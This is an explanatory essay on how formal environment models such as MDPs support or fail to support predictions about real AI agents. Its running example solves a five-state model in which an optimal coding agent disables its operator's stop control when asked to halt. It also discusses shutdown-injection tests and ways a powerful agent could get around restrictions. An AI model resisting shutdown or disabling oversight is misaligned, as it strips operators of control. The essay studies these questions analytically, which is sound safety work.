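# When Abstract Environment Models Support Predictions About Real AI Agents

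## What an environment model is and what can be claimed from it

An environment model is a formal description of the situations an agent can be in, what the agent can do in each, and what happens as a result. AI researchers use these models to train agents and to predict what agents will do. Such a prediction starts with a result about the model, such as a proof that the highest-scoring agent would prevent its operator from switching it off. Applying that result to a target system, meaning a real agent in its real surroundings, requires bridging assumptions, which are premises from outside the model that connect it to the target system. The proof does not establish these assumptions, and if one is false, a correct theorem can lead to a false prediction.

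The standard environment model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to work by the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957. It has five parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* therefore requires the modeler to define the state so that it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

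### A software agent with a stop control

Suppose a software agent works on tasks, such as fixing a bug, while an operator watches and can stop it. Five states are enough to describe one task: the agent is *working*; the operator has asked it to halt and it has not yet responded (*stop requested*); the agent has switched off the stop control and carries on (*unstoppable*); the task is *finished*; or the agent has *stopped* before the end. Each time step is one turn of the agent.

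| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | work | finished | 0.2 | 1 |
| working | work | working | 0.7 | 0 |
| working | work | stop requested | 0.1 | 0 |
| working | disable | unstoppable | 1 | 0 |
| stop requested | comply | stopped | 1 | 0 |
| stop requested | disable | unstoppable | 1 | 0 |
| unstoppable | work | finished | 0.2 | 1 |
| unstoppable | work | unstoppable | 0.8 | 0 |

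The states *finished* and *stopped* lead only back to themselves and give no reward. The discount factor, written γ, is 0.9. These numbers are invented for the example, though the 0.1 has some basis in real use. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, which show that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Users also interrupt only to give feedback, so 0.1 is probably too high for an outright stop. The only reward in the table is the 1 for finishing, so the agent gets no reward for staying switched on or for obeying.

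A policy specifies which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. This agent has two options while working and two when a stop request arrives, so it has four policies without randomness. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. A reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), so a task finished on the tenth step from now is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) restates a classical result that every MDP has at least one optimal policy without randomness.

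The values under an optimal policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, p is the transition probability and r is the reward. In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available there. An action is worth the average, over its possible outcomes, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

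The table is small enough to solve by hand. In *unstoppable* there is one action, and V = 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives V = 0.714. In *stop requested*, complying is worth 0 and disabling is worth 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.643, so disabling is optimal. In *working*, the agent can get 0.643 by disabling the control at once, or 0.697 by continuing to work and disabling it only if a request comes. An agent that always complies gets 0.541. The optimal policy is to work normally until the operator asks the agent to stop, and then disable the stop control. The exact values depend on the invented numbers, but this policy is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because continuing the task has positive value and *stopped* has a value of 0.

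So far the agent has always known which state it is in, but real agents usually do not. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by having each state produce observations with certain probabilities, and the agent acts on the history of its observations and actions. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a system for training software agents, treats the full snapshot of the running agent as the state, the input to the language model as the observation, and the entire output of one model call as a single action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the observation in the simulated shop WebShop as the current web page together with the shopping instruction, and the action as a line of text that searches or clicks. The agent has to form a belief about the underlying state from such observations. In the stop-control example,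 it sees a message rather than the label *stop requested*. The message may come from the operator or from a document where somebody planted it, and how the agent should respond depends on how likely it thinks each source is.

### Four kinds of claim

**Something can happen.** In the model, an event can happen if some policy reaches it with probability above zero. The agent can get from *stop requested* to *unstoppable* because the table has a row for that transition. The same claim about a real coding agent requires little more than a counterpart to that row, such as write access to the process that enforces the stop. A single reproducible case is enough to establish the claim. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such a case is strong evidence that a system is capable of a behavior, but that if the behavior is rare, clean tests, however many,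 provide little evidence that the system is incapable of it.

A possibility claim can also refute a claim of necessity. Someone may hold that an agent will resist shutdown only if its designers gave it a wish to survive. The table contains no such wish, and the optimal policy still resists shutdown. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, describes a well-known social model that was used this way, but argues that modelers must still explain which sense of "possible" they mean and what background knowledge supports it. This applies here too, because a row in the table may describe a step that the agent lacks the permissions to take on a real server, and that step is then not possible in any sense the operator cares about.

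**A claim that something tends to happen** is about propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes propensity from capability, which is roughly what a system would succeed at if it tried. For example, a system may be capable of giving dangerous instructions but tend not to give them. General ability is also a weak predictor of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the safety scores of the models it tested and their rating on a common measure of language ability.

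A claim about a tendency is a claim about most cases, so it requires specifying the cases and how much weight each gets. Suppose the designers add a reward c for complying with a stop request. The optimal policy then disables the control only if c is below 0.643. If all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely, optimal agents disable the control in 64% of cases, and one may say that they tend to disable it. If c ranges evenly from 0 to 2, the share is 32% and they tend not to, even though the environment is the same. Theorems about power-seeking are claims of this kind about most reward functions. The same problem affects measurement, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects to existing propensity scores partly because they shift with the mixture of situations in the benchmark.

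**Something will happen this often.** Once a policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a process that moves between states with known probabilities, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, so we can calculate how often an event will occur. Under the optimal policy, the agent disables the control whenever a stop request arrives before the task is done. On each turn the chance of a request is 0.1 and the chance of finishing is 0.2, so this happens in 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third, of tasks. With the new users' interruption rate of 5%, the share would be one fifth.

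A claim about how often something happens needs accurate numbers as well as the right ordering of options. The ordering in the example holds for any discount factor, but a modest change in the operator's habits would change the one-third figure. That figure is also based on the agent disabling the control at every request. If a real agent does so at 1% of requests, the share of tasks falls to about 0.3%, and someone has to measure that 1%. Kaur calculates that when the true rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent trials to have less than a 5% chance of never seeing the agent disable the control. At a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

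**Something will change if we intervene.** Suppose the developers make the stop control tamper-proof from the moment the operator uses it, which deletes the row that leads from *stop requested* to *unstoppable*. The predicted effect depends on whether the agent adapts to the change. If it otherwise behaves as before, the share of tasks in which it disables the control falls from one third to zero. If it adopts the policy that is optimal in the changed model, it disables the control on the first turn of every task. This is because waiting for a request now means being stopped, so working on is worth 0.541, while disabling the control in advance is still worth 0.643.

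No one could have told from logs recorded before the change whether the agent was planning afresh or repeating a fixed habit, because both kinds of agent would have left identical records. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates the general point with a shop that cannot tell from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled its price, since customers will respond to the new price and may have had other reasons for their choices when prices rose in the past. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

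Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This does not imply that requiring permission before the agent touches its stop control would block only 3% of attempts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic also notes, and an operator may answer differently when asked to let the agent disable its stop control.

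When the four kinds of claim are similarly precise, each needs more support than the one before. A tendency needs a weighting of cases as well as a possibility, a frequency also needs measured numbers, and the effect of an intervention also needs those numbers to stay the same, or change in a known way, when somebody changes the system. This order can fail when the claims differ in precision. For example, "The agent cannot edit the file once we remove write access" is a claim about an intervention, but it is safer than most claims about frequency.

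### From a theorem to a prediction

In the five-state model, it is a small theorem that if the agent is rewarded only for finishing, the optimal policy disables the stop control when the operator tries to use it. This theorem supports the prediction that a deployed coding agent will resist its operator only if five premises all hold. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together a probability of about 0.33. If a premise fails, the prediction may still come true, but the theorem is no reason to expect it. The claim that an agent could resist its operator requires less, since it does not depend on the goals most agents have.

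1. The model can express the question. An agent that reports having stopped and quietly carries on has no place in the table, so the table is no guide to whether agents will do that. Several agents that affect one another are also out of reach. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single-agent MDP no longer suffices there and that the modeler needs a Markov game, in which each agent has its own rewards.

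2. The dropped details do not matter. *Working* covers the first minute of a trivial task and the last minute of a week-long one, and *stop requested* covers both a verified command and a suspicious line in a web page. Every model lumps situations together like this, which researchers call state abstraction. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, has the example of a hiker who can find the way back to camp with a map of six places and no clouds or birds on it. Whether the same six places would do depends on the problem, and the entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the question of what the states and actions are fundamental and often overlooked, since different answers lead to extremely different behavior.

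3. The assumed goals resemble the agent's. In the example everything turns on whether complying is worth more or less than 0.643 of a finished task to the agent, and the table simply puts it at zero. Writing goals as a reward is itself an assumption. Abel and colleagues report that a reward of the usual kind can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these is that the agent can rank any two outcomes, which people often cannot do.

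4. The trained agent acts as the modeled agent does. Even with the right goals, a trained policy need not be optimal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls optimality an ideal that agents can only approximate, and gives the example of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which plays with exceptional skill and may still choose badly in a large fraction of positions, the ones that never come up against experts. Nor is there a standard model of the agent to fall back on, as Abel and colleagues complain, in the way that the MDP is a standard model of the environment.

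*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the gap in language-model agents. The researchers trained a linear readout to recover, from the internal activations of three open models, which available action was better. In a small maze that the agent saw only piece by piece, the readout was right while the agent chose a worse move in 34% to 58% of states. The reverse occurred in under 2%. In WebShop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. The models are small by current standards, and an agent does not necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from its activations. Still, a prediction that these agents take the better action whenever they represent it would have been wrong for at least a third of decisions.

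5. A test could have shown otherwise. "Agents may resist shutdown" fits an agent that complies 99 times in 100 and equally one that complies once, so no experiment bears on it until someone names a rate and a setting. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes an experiment that could embarrass a more definite forecast: the method injects a shutdown request into the agent's context in the middle of an ordinary benchmark task, gives the agent a way to verify the request, and records whether it halts. How much the outcome counts depends on what the rival hypotheses imply. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure draws out the bad behavior from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and a single clean result then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. If the procedure draws it out from 90% of both, a clean result shifts them by nothing.

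## How a simplified model can inform us about the world

Every environment model violates some of these premises to some degree. For example, the stop-control table gives its agent two options at a time, while a real coding agent can write any line of text. Economists and biologists also use models whose assumptions they know to be false, and they still learn from some of them. Philosophers and modelers disagree about what makes such models informative despite their false assumptions.

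### A record of correct predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, held that the only test of a theory is whether its predictions hold for the class of events it covers, and that its assumptions do not have to describe reality.

The main example is the physics formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance s, in feet, that a body falls in t seconds in a vacuum, where g is about 32. It predicts that a ball dropped from a 100-foot roof lands after 2.5 seconds. This is very nearly right for a compact ball, even though the ball falls through air at a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch. The formula is very inaccurate for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum. It predicts that the ball falls the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and keeps speeding up, but a real ball reaches its top speed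 well before it hits the ground. Measuring the air pressure alone would therefore not show where the formula works. Friedman concludes that the hypothesis includes a statement of where the formula works, and that scientists revise this statement as they gain experience.

Friedman extends the point to people. An expert billiard player makes shots as if solving the equations of motion, and we can rely on this because a player who did not get roughly the same results would not be an expert. One can make the same argument about trained agents. Training weeds out policies that score badly, so the remaining policies may act as if they were maximizing the score, however they work internally. However, training can only weed out mistakes in situations that came up during training, as the earlier TD-Gammon example shows.

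The main weakness of this account is that it provides no way to judge a prediction until someone has compared similar predictions with outcomes. Forecasts of human choice have a long record of such comparisons, but forecasts about agents more capable than any yet built have none. Even a good record may be insufficient to predict what happens after a change, just as the stop-control agent's logs were insufficient to determine whether it was planning or following a habit.

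One of Friedman's examples has this problem. The leaves on a tree are placed as if each leaf had sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbors. Taken literally, this predicts that leaves will move when a new building shades the tree. The biological explanation is that leaves grow and survive better in the sun, which predicts that the shaded leaves will stay put and do badly. Friedman also prefers the biological explanation, because it belongs to a more general theory with more chances to be wrong. But it also describes the mechanism, so we can use it to work out which changes would make the "as if" prediction fail.

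### Agreement among different models

Without a record of predictions, a modeler can still check whether a result depends on the false assumptions. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision together, so modelers have to sacrifice one. Theorems about optimal agents in arbitrary MDPs mostly give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and to treat the same problem with several models that make different simplifications. If the models all led to a similar result, Levins called it a "robust theorem", because it depends little on the simplifications in any one model.

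The worked example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. One of Levins's models has two distinct habitats and assumes that every type of organism loses fitness in the same way as conditions move away from its ideal. Another allows a continuous range of environments and fixes only the total fitness that a population can spread across them. Both models support the claim, but they also both assume that populations move toward the optimum, and they leave out genetics. Levins therefore added a third model with one gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

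Other results do not hold when the model changes. Biologists had derived from the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, that a high growth rate r leads to a smaller average population x. Levins points out that adding a term −px for losses to outside predators can reverse this result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

The result in the stop-control example holds when the discount factor or the chance of finishing the task changes, but it reverses if the reward for complying is large enough. The growth-rate result can similarly reverse when predators are added to the population model. A modeler who varied only the probabilities would think the stop-control result much more robust than it is.

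Orzack and Sober (1993) made the standard objection to Levins, that agreement among models establishes a result only if at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may agree because they share an error. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (Plutynski 2006) replies to their critique and argues that Levins's strategies apply to evolutionary theory too. In practice, the value of agreement depends largely on whether the modeler varied the doubtful assumptions. For example, ten theorems about optimal agents provide no evidence that the result holds for agents that are not optimal, even if each theorem assumes a very different environment.

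### Credible worlds and toy models

Robustness has another limit. Writing as a working economist, Sugden (2000) points out in *Credible Worlds* that comparing models with one another supports conclusions only about models. The paper examines two famous examples to find out how economists use models to draw conclusions about real markets and cities.

In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows the quality of a particular car. At any price p, owners offer only cars that are worth p or less to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero, these cars are worth an average of p/2 to their owners, and therefore 0.75p to a buyer. Since this is less than p at any price, no buyer will pay it and no cars are sold.

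Thomas Schelling's model of segregation uses two kinds of coin on an eight-by-eight board. A coin stays where it is if at least, say, a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The board usually ends up sharply segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where up to two thirds of its neighbors are of the other kind.

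Sugden argues that these models describe imaginary places, not simplified versions of real ones. Schelling made up his checkerboard city, and no one could get it by removing details from Norwich. Drawing conclusions about a real city from it is an induction, much like expecting segregation in Cleveland after finding it in Baltimore and Philadelphia. Both inferences require a judgment that the cities are similar in the respects that matter. We can be more confident in the inference if the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about causes, just as a realistic novel describes people who could exist. The model's assumptions should also fit together. Sugden faults models that mix very rational and very limited behavior without good reason.

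The stop-control table has some of this fault. Its agent plans perfectly, while its operator is a fixed probability of 0.1 and never notices that the control is off. A real operator would probably notice eventually and stop the agent another way, and an agent that plans that well would take this into account.

Credibility is a matter of judgment, and Sugden admits he has only a few criteria for it. A vivid story can also seem credible without being likely. Several philosophers, including Mäki and Grüne-Yanoff, think Schelling showed only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (2023), Sugden replies that even then Schelling must mean that the explanation may be true of actual cities, which is a stronger claim than that it is free of contradiction. He also criticizes theorists who present a model as an explanation, call it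 a mere exercise when a well-informed audience objects, and later present it as an explanation again. Theorists could do the same with a theorem about shutdown, which is a good reason to state from the start whether the claim is that resistance can happen or that it will.

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) offers a way to decide how much to claim on the basis of a toy model. Toy models are extremely simple and highly idealized, and their purpose, according to the paper, is to give scientists understanding. Some are embedded in a well-confirmed theory. For example, a physicist who treats a planet as a point can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how much error this causes. Under certain conditions, an embedded model can explain how something actually comes about. Other toy models are autonomous, meaning they are not embedded in such a theory, and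 in important cases they are best read as explaining only how something could come about.

The stop-control table is autonomous by this standard, because the mathematics of MDPs, though well developed, is not an empirically confirmed theory of what training produces. We therefore cannot use it to predict how far a trained agent will depart from the optimal policy. The distinction between embedded and autonomous models is a reason for caution, but it is little help to someone who has only an autonomous model and needs a prediction.

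### The extrapolator's circle

If a model's usefulness depends on its similarity to the target system, we need to establish that similarity before relying on the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the difficulty of doing this the extrapolator's circle. Showing that the model is similar to the target in the relevant respects seems to require already knowing how the target behaves, which would make the model unnecessary.

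Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms in the model and the target stage by stage, and only at the stages where they are likely to differ. In one of Steel's examples, toxicologists wanted to know whether rats or mice are the better guide to how aflatoxin B1, a mold poison, affects people. The poison causes liver cancer in rats at doses that hardly affect mice. In all three species, the liver first turns the poison into a reactive form, and this stage is similar enough to set aside. Enzymes then neutralize part of the reactive form, and the rest damages DNA. Mice have an unusually effective enzyme that protects them at the neutralizing stage. Researchers can examine that stage in human tissue without waiting for anyone to develop cancer, and there people resemble rats more than mice. Steel adds that some comparisons can replace others. If any important difference early in the process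 would have to show up in the amount of DNA damage, researchers need only compare the damage.

In the stop-control example the mechanism has roughly five stages:

- a stop request arrives;
- the agent recognizes it as the operator's;
- the agent favors disabling the control over complying;
- the agent has write access to the process that enforces the stop;
- its command actually takes that process down.

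An operator can check the agent's write access by reading the permissions, without seeing the agent disable anything. If the agent has no access by any route, the prediction fails at that stage and the operator doesn't need to check the others. Checking what the agent favors is much harder. The obvious way is to send it a stop request and watch, which comes close to observing the behavior the model was supposed to predict. Stage-by-stage comparison is therefore better at ruling out a prediction than at confirming one.

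The method also requires knowing where differences are likely. Toxicologists know this from long experience with related species. Developers have some experience with earlier versions of an agent, but a new training method may change a stage they didn't think to check.

### The spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio spectrum licenses in 1994, using rules that game theorists helped design. The auctions became a showcase for economic theory. The broadband auction that ended in March 1995 raised about $7 billion for 99 licenses. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Francesco Guala have each examined how much of the auctions' success was due to the theory.

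Theory gave the FCC a reason to hold its spectrum auctions in the open. Milgrom and Weber had proved in 1982 that, under certain assumptions, the seller of a single item can expect at least as much from open bidding as from sealed bids, because bidders who see the bids of others learn something about what the item is worth and are less afraid of overpaying. But the FCC was selling many licenses, and a license for one region could be worth more to a company that also held the license for the region next to it. No theorem covered such an auction with the full set of rules the FCC needed, such as how long a bidder could sit out before losing the right to bid.

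Laboratory testbeds supplied much of what was missing. Charles Plott and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology ran small auctions in which participants bid for real money. They had to test whole packages of rules, together with the software, because the effect of one rule depended on the others. That interaction is a serious problem for the approach of proving one theorem per rule and adding up the results.

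Alexandrova concludes that a model of this sort works as an open formula. It suggests that a feature, such as open bidding, causes a certain behavior under some conditions, but it does not specify those conditions. The experiments identify them and also provide the evidence that the design will work. Guala points out that the designers could also make the real auction resemble the laboratory. They used the rules and procedures they had tested, so they had less to extrapolate.

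Developers of AI agents can do some of this too, for example by deploying an agent with the same fixed set of tools and permissions they tested it with. But they have less control than an auctioneer, whose rules limit what bidders can do, because a coding agent may encounter any input from its users, their files or the internet. The account also assumes that people can test a design before it matters. The FCC could do this by running a small auction at Caltech, but nobody can run a small version of a catastrophe to see whether the rules prevent it.

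### Conditions for models of AI risk

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) address this last case in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They ask what a model must contain to help us evaluate a particular argument, and do not require it to predict the outcome.

The paper introduces the idea with an example in which Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. Any model that can evaluate Bob's argument must represent the directions of the Moon and the rocket, the Moon's movement, and the length of the flight. Such a model may be inaccurate in many other ways and still be useful for this, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to evaluate the argument, even if everything else in it is exact.

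A model can meet all three conditions and still give no answer. Kovarik and colleagues describe one in which the Moon moves but has no diameter. The real Moon is about 3,500 kilometers across and travels about one kilometer per second, so a rocket aimed at its center at launch and flying straight would hit it only if it arrived within about half an hour. We couldn't calculate that limit without the diameter. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient because each comes from a step that Bob stated, and Bob did not mention the Moon's size.

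The argument about AI that they analyze concludes that almost any goal, pursued with unlimited optimizing power, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. The argument has four steps:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics.
2. A misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource.
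3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their environment.
4. Restrictions fail against a powerful agent. It can act through other agents, copy itself or build tools, attack the restriction physically, or do something that nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues derive conditions NC1 to NC4 from these steps. NC4 has four parts, one for each way around a restriction, and a model must satisfy at least one of them. NC0 and FS would apply to any theoretical analysis and do not come from the argument.

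| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC0 | Somebody designed or chose the model mainly to be a reasonably accurate model of the subject | The theory of chess meets this for real games of chess, but not as a metaphor for medieval war |
| NC1 | The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | A model with actions labeled "help" and "harm" fails |
| NC2 | The agent can alter or dismantle almost any part of the environment | Gather Town, a virtual meeting place, fails because its many parts are inert |
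| NC3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without humans fails |
| NC4.1 | Other agents or powerful optimizing processes react flexibly | The game Diplomacy against capable people passes; *The Sims*, with its rigid characters, fails |
| NC4.2 | The agent can copy itself | Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a virtual computer, passes |
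| NC4.3 | Every restriction on the agent is part of the environment | A thought experiment that keeps the agent's utility function outside the universe fails |
| NC4.4 | Some of what can happen is unknown to the agent's designer | A boat-racing game with an exploit its designers had not foreseen passes to a limited degree |
| FS | Outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal | Simple MDPs and some kinds of poker pass; a simulation of the whole world fails |

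NC2 is easy to violate without noticing, because designers usually include only the outcomes that matter for the task they have in mind. For example, a modeled door might have only two states, open and closed. An agent in that model can't break the door down, so we can't infer from its behavior whether a real agent would.

A model that fails FS, unlike one that fails any of the others, can still be informative, since researchers can put agents into it and observe how the agents behave. But they can't use it to make a rigorous theoretical argument.

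The five-state table from the stop-control example meets FS, since we solved it by hand, but fails almost all the other conditions. It violates NC1 because *finished* and *stopped* are basic elements with rewards attached. The agent can alter only the stop control, and no state represents human extinction. The table also falls short of NC4, since the operator does not react, the agent cannot copy itself, and the designer knew everything in the table. It meets NC4.3 only in part, because the stop control is inside the environment, where the agent can attack it, but the reward and the list of permitted actions are not.

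NC0 is harder to judge. The modeler chose the states to resemble a real coding agent but invented most of the numbers. Kovarik and colleagues warn against doing this, using the speed of the Moon as an example. The invented numbers matter more for the one-third figure than for the finding that disabling beats complying.

These failures make the table useless for evaluating the argument about extinction, but it was meant to evaluate a smaller argument about whether an optimal agent would resist being stopped. For that, a model needs a task, a stop that ends the task, and an action that prevents the stop, and the table has all three. The conditions a model must meet depend on the argument, so no model is informative in general.

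A simple gridworld does little better than the table. Suppose an agent moves one square at a time across a small board toward a goal, must avoid lava squares, and can open and close a door. A computer can solve this quickly, so the gridworld passes FS. It fails NC1 because the harm we want to avoid is a type of square, and it fails NC2 because the agent can change nothing except the door. A designer could add an action that creates a second agent, which would satisfy NC4.2, or name one square "humanity" and let the agent destroy it, which would supply an outcome for NC3. But representing humanity as one square is hardly an attempt at accuracy, and the gridworld would still fail NC1 because humanity would be a basic element of the model.

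### Why richer models are hard to solve

Changing the model to meet the conditions makes it grow quickly. If the board has 20 objects, each of which can be intact, altered or destroyed, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, not counting the agent's position. If other agents react to what the agent does, its best policy depends on theirs. Unknown possibilities conflict directly with FS, because experts cannot prove that a strategy is near-optimal in an environment whose workings they do not know. To get around this, one person could design the environment and another, who knows less about it, could design the agent, but the environment would still have to be simple enough to solve.

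Kovarik and colleagues point out that the real world meets every condition except FS. They suspect that any model that meets NC0 to NC4 may be too complex for rigorous analysis, while experiments might require building the systems that people worry about. Current scientific methods could then fail to detect the risk, if it exists. They do not prove this, and they allow that researchers may be able to split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model.

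FS may also be stronger than a theorem requires. It requires near-optimal strategies for every goal of interest, but one can often show that a strategy is bad without finding the best one. In the stop-control table, comparing *unstoppable* with *stopped* is enough to rule out complying, and the same comparison works in a model far too large to solve. Such proofs may therefore apply to models that fail FS, although they establish less than a full solution would.

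### Refuting a universal claim

A model that fails most of these conditions can still refute a universal claim if it falls within the claim's scope. In Akerlof's model, every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, yet no cars are sold. This refutes the natural assumption that cars will be sold whenever buyers value them more than their owners do, even though no real market has only two types of trader. Schelling's coins likewise show that sharp segregation does not imply a strong preference for it.

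Some claims in AI safety are universal. If someone claims that a training method produces agents that accept shutdown in every MDP, one small gridworld in which the method produces an agent that resists shutdown refutes the claim. Success in that gridworld would provide little support, because the claim also covers every other MDP.

A claim about the real world is harder to refute in this way. Suppose that an optimal agent in some gridworld pursues a badly specified goal and does no harm. This refutes the claim that a misspecified goal must, as a matter of logic, lead to disaster, but not the argument that Kovarik and colleagues analyze, which relies on facts that the gridworld leaves out, such as the fact that almost anything can serve as a resource. That argument also concerns almost all goals, so one harmless goal would not contradict it even in a perfect model.

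## Formal models of human choice: forecasts that held and forecasts that failed

Economists have fitted formal models to people's choices for decades and have sometimes checked the models' predictions against what people did. People differ from trained AI agents in many ways, but inferring behavior from a formal model takes the same form for both.

### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway. Transport planners then relied mostly on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of all trips to work. It was based loosely on a gravity model and partly on local enthusiasm for the project.

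The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to forecast the same number from the choices of individual travelers. In a retrospective for Access Magazine, he explains that adding up trips by zone loses details that affect the choice, such as whether a traveler has a car available when the trip has to be made. In his kind of model, each way of traveling has a value V, which depends on features such as its cost, the waiting time and the walk to the stop. Each person also has tastes that the researcher cannot observe, and chooses the option with the highest total. If these unobserved tastes are independent across options and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the share of people who choose option i is

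P(i) = exp V(i) / Σⱼ exp V(j)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the multinomial logit model. Researchers can use existing cars and buses to estimate how much travelers care about an extra minute or an extra dollar. They can then forecast demand for a railway nobody has ridden by describing it in minutes and dollars.

McFadden's team surveyed travelers in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

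The forecast came so close partly by luck. McFadden writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, which would make the BART forecast too high. They also overestimated how many people would take the bus once BART was open, which would make the BART forecast too low. A planner who used the same model to plan station parking would probably have built too little, even though the total was close.

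### Red buses and blue buses

The formula behind this success also has a well-known failure, which economists usually explain with a thought experiment adapted from an objection that Gerard Debreu made in 1960. Suppose commuters can go by car or by red bus, and the two have equal value. The formula gives each a share of 1/2. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Commuters don't care about the color, so half of them should still drive, and a quarter should take each color of bus. But the formula now has three options of equal value, so it gives each a share of 1/3 and wrongly predicts that fewer commuters will drive.

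The error comes from assuming that unobserved tastes are independent across options. Someone who dislikes red buses because they are crowded will dislike blue ones too, but in the model each commuter's taste for blue buses is unrelated to their taste for red ones, so the bus gets two chances to be the favorite. The error also shows in the ratio of two shares, P(car)/P(red bus) = exp(V(car) − V(red bus)), which does not change when a third option is added or removed.

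A common repair, the nested logit model, groups similar options and allows unobserved tastes for them to be correlated. In this example, the car's share becomes 1/(1 + 2^λ), where λ runs from 0 to 1 and is smaller when the two buses are closer substitutes. At λ = 1 the share is 1/3, as before, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches 1/2. However, a city that has only had red buses has no data to estimate λ, so the modeler has to know from another source that the paint is irrelevant.

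This may partly explain why McFadden's team predicted too many bus riders. Under the plain logit formula, a new railway takes passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares. If the railway is a closer substitute for the bus than for the car, it takes more bus riders than the formula predicts, and the forecast of bus ridership is too high.

Some models of AI agents use the same formula to turn the values of actions into probabilities. If complying with a stop request and disabling the stop control have equal value, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If the modeler then lists two equivalent commands for disabling the control, the predicted probability of disabling it rises to 2/3, even though the agent has not changed.

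### One manager's bus engines

A commuter's choice takes place in a single step, but Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, fitted an MDP to a series of decisions by one person. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which buses should get a rebuilt engine. Replacing engines too early wasted money, and waiting too long risked breakdowns.

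The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The actions are to keep the engine or replace it. The cost of keeping it rises with mileage, while replacing it costs a fixed sum and resets the mileage to zero. Each action also has a random cost that Zurcher sees and the researcher does not, which may depend, for example, on whether the workshop has a free bay. Each month, a bus stays in the same interval with a probability of about 0.35, moves up one with a probability of 0.64, and two with a probability of 0.01. Rust searched for the costs that made Zurcher's decisions most probable, solving the MDP again for each set of costs he tried. The data covered 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions between 1974 and 1985.

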